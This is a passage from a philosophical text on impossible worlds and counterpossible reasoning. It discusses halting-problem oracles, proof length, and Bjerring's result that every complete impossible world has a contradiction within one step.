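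*Impossible worlds are here to stay*, Berto's recent reply to Williamson and Kit Fine, describes a type of impossible world that need not contain any of the nontrivial logical consequences of what is true there. Even a short proof from the supposition therefore does not guarantee that its conclusion holds in that world.

For some mathematical suppositions, we can avoid the question of closeness. No program solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. Matthias Jenny points out that computability theorists still distinguish between what would and would not be computable if the halting problem were. They imagine a machine with an oracle for the halting problem. Such a machine can determine which formulas are logically valid, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. *The counterpossibles of science* criticizes Jenny's argument and others that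 appeal to scientific practice. A vacuist can say that a theorem about machines with oracles is an ordinary truth and supposes nothing impossible. Either way, the theorem holds however long its proof is. Doing the same for A()=1 would give us an objective answer, but we would need to know which other programs should receive the new output.

The philosophical theories closest to proof length concern what a reasoner can fail to notice. Jago excludes obviously impossible worlds, roughly those from which a contradiction can be derived in a few easy steps, and leaves the boundary vague. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper describe reasoners by what they can infer within a given number of steps. Both approaches use the number of steps to limit a reasoner's ignorance, but not to rank impossible worlds by closeness or to decide what would have happened under a false supposition.

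An earlier result of Bjerring's shows why such a ranking would be difficult. Suppose an impossible world is complete, meaning that for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation, and suppose its sentences lead to a contradiction only after a million steps. If the world lacks any line of that proof, it contains the negation of the first missing line. But it also contains all the earlier lines, from which the missing line follows in a single step. If no line is missing, the world contains the contradiction itself. So every complete impossible world has a contradiction at most one step away, and the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction can distinguish only between incomplete descriptions, such as PA together with A()=1.
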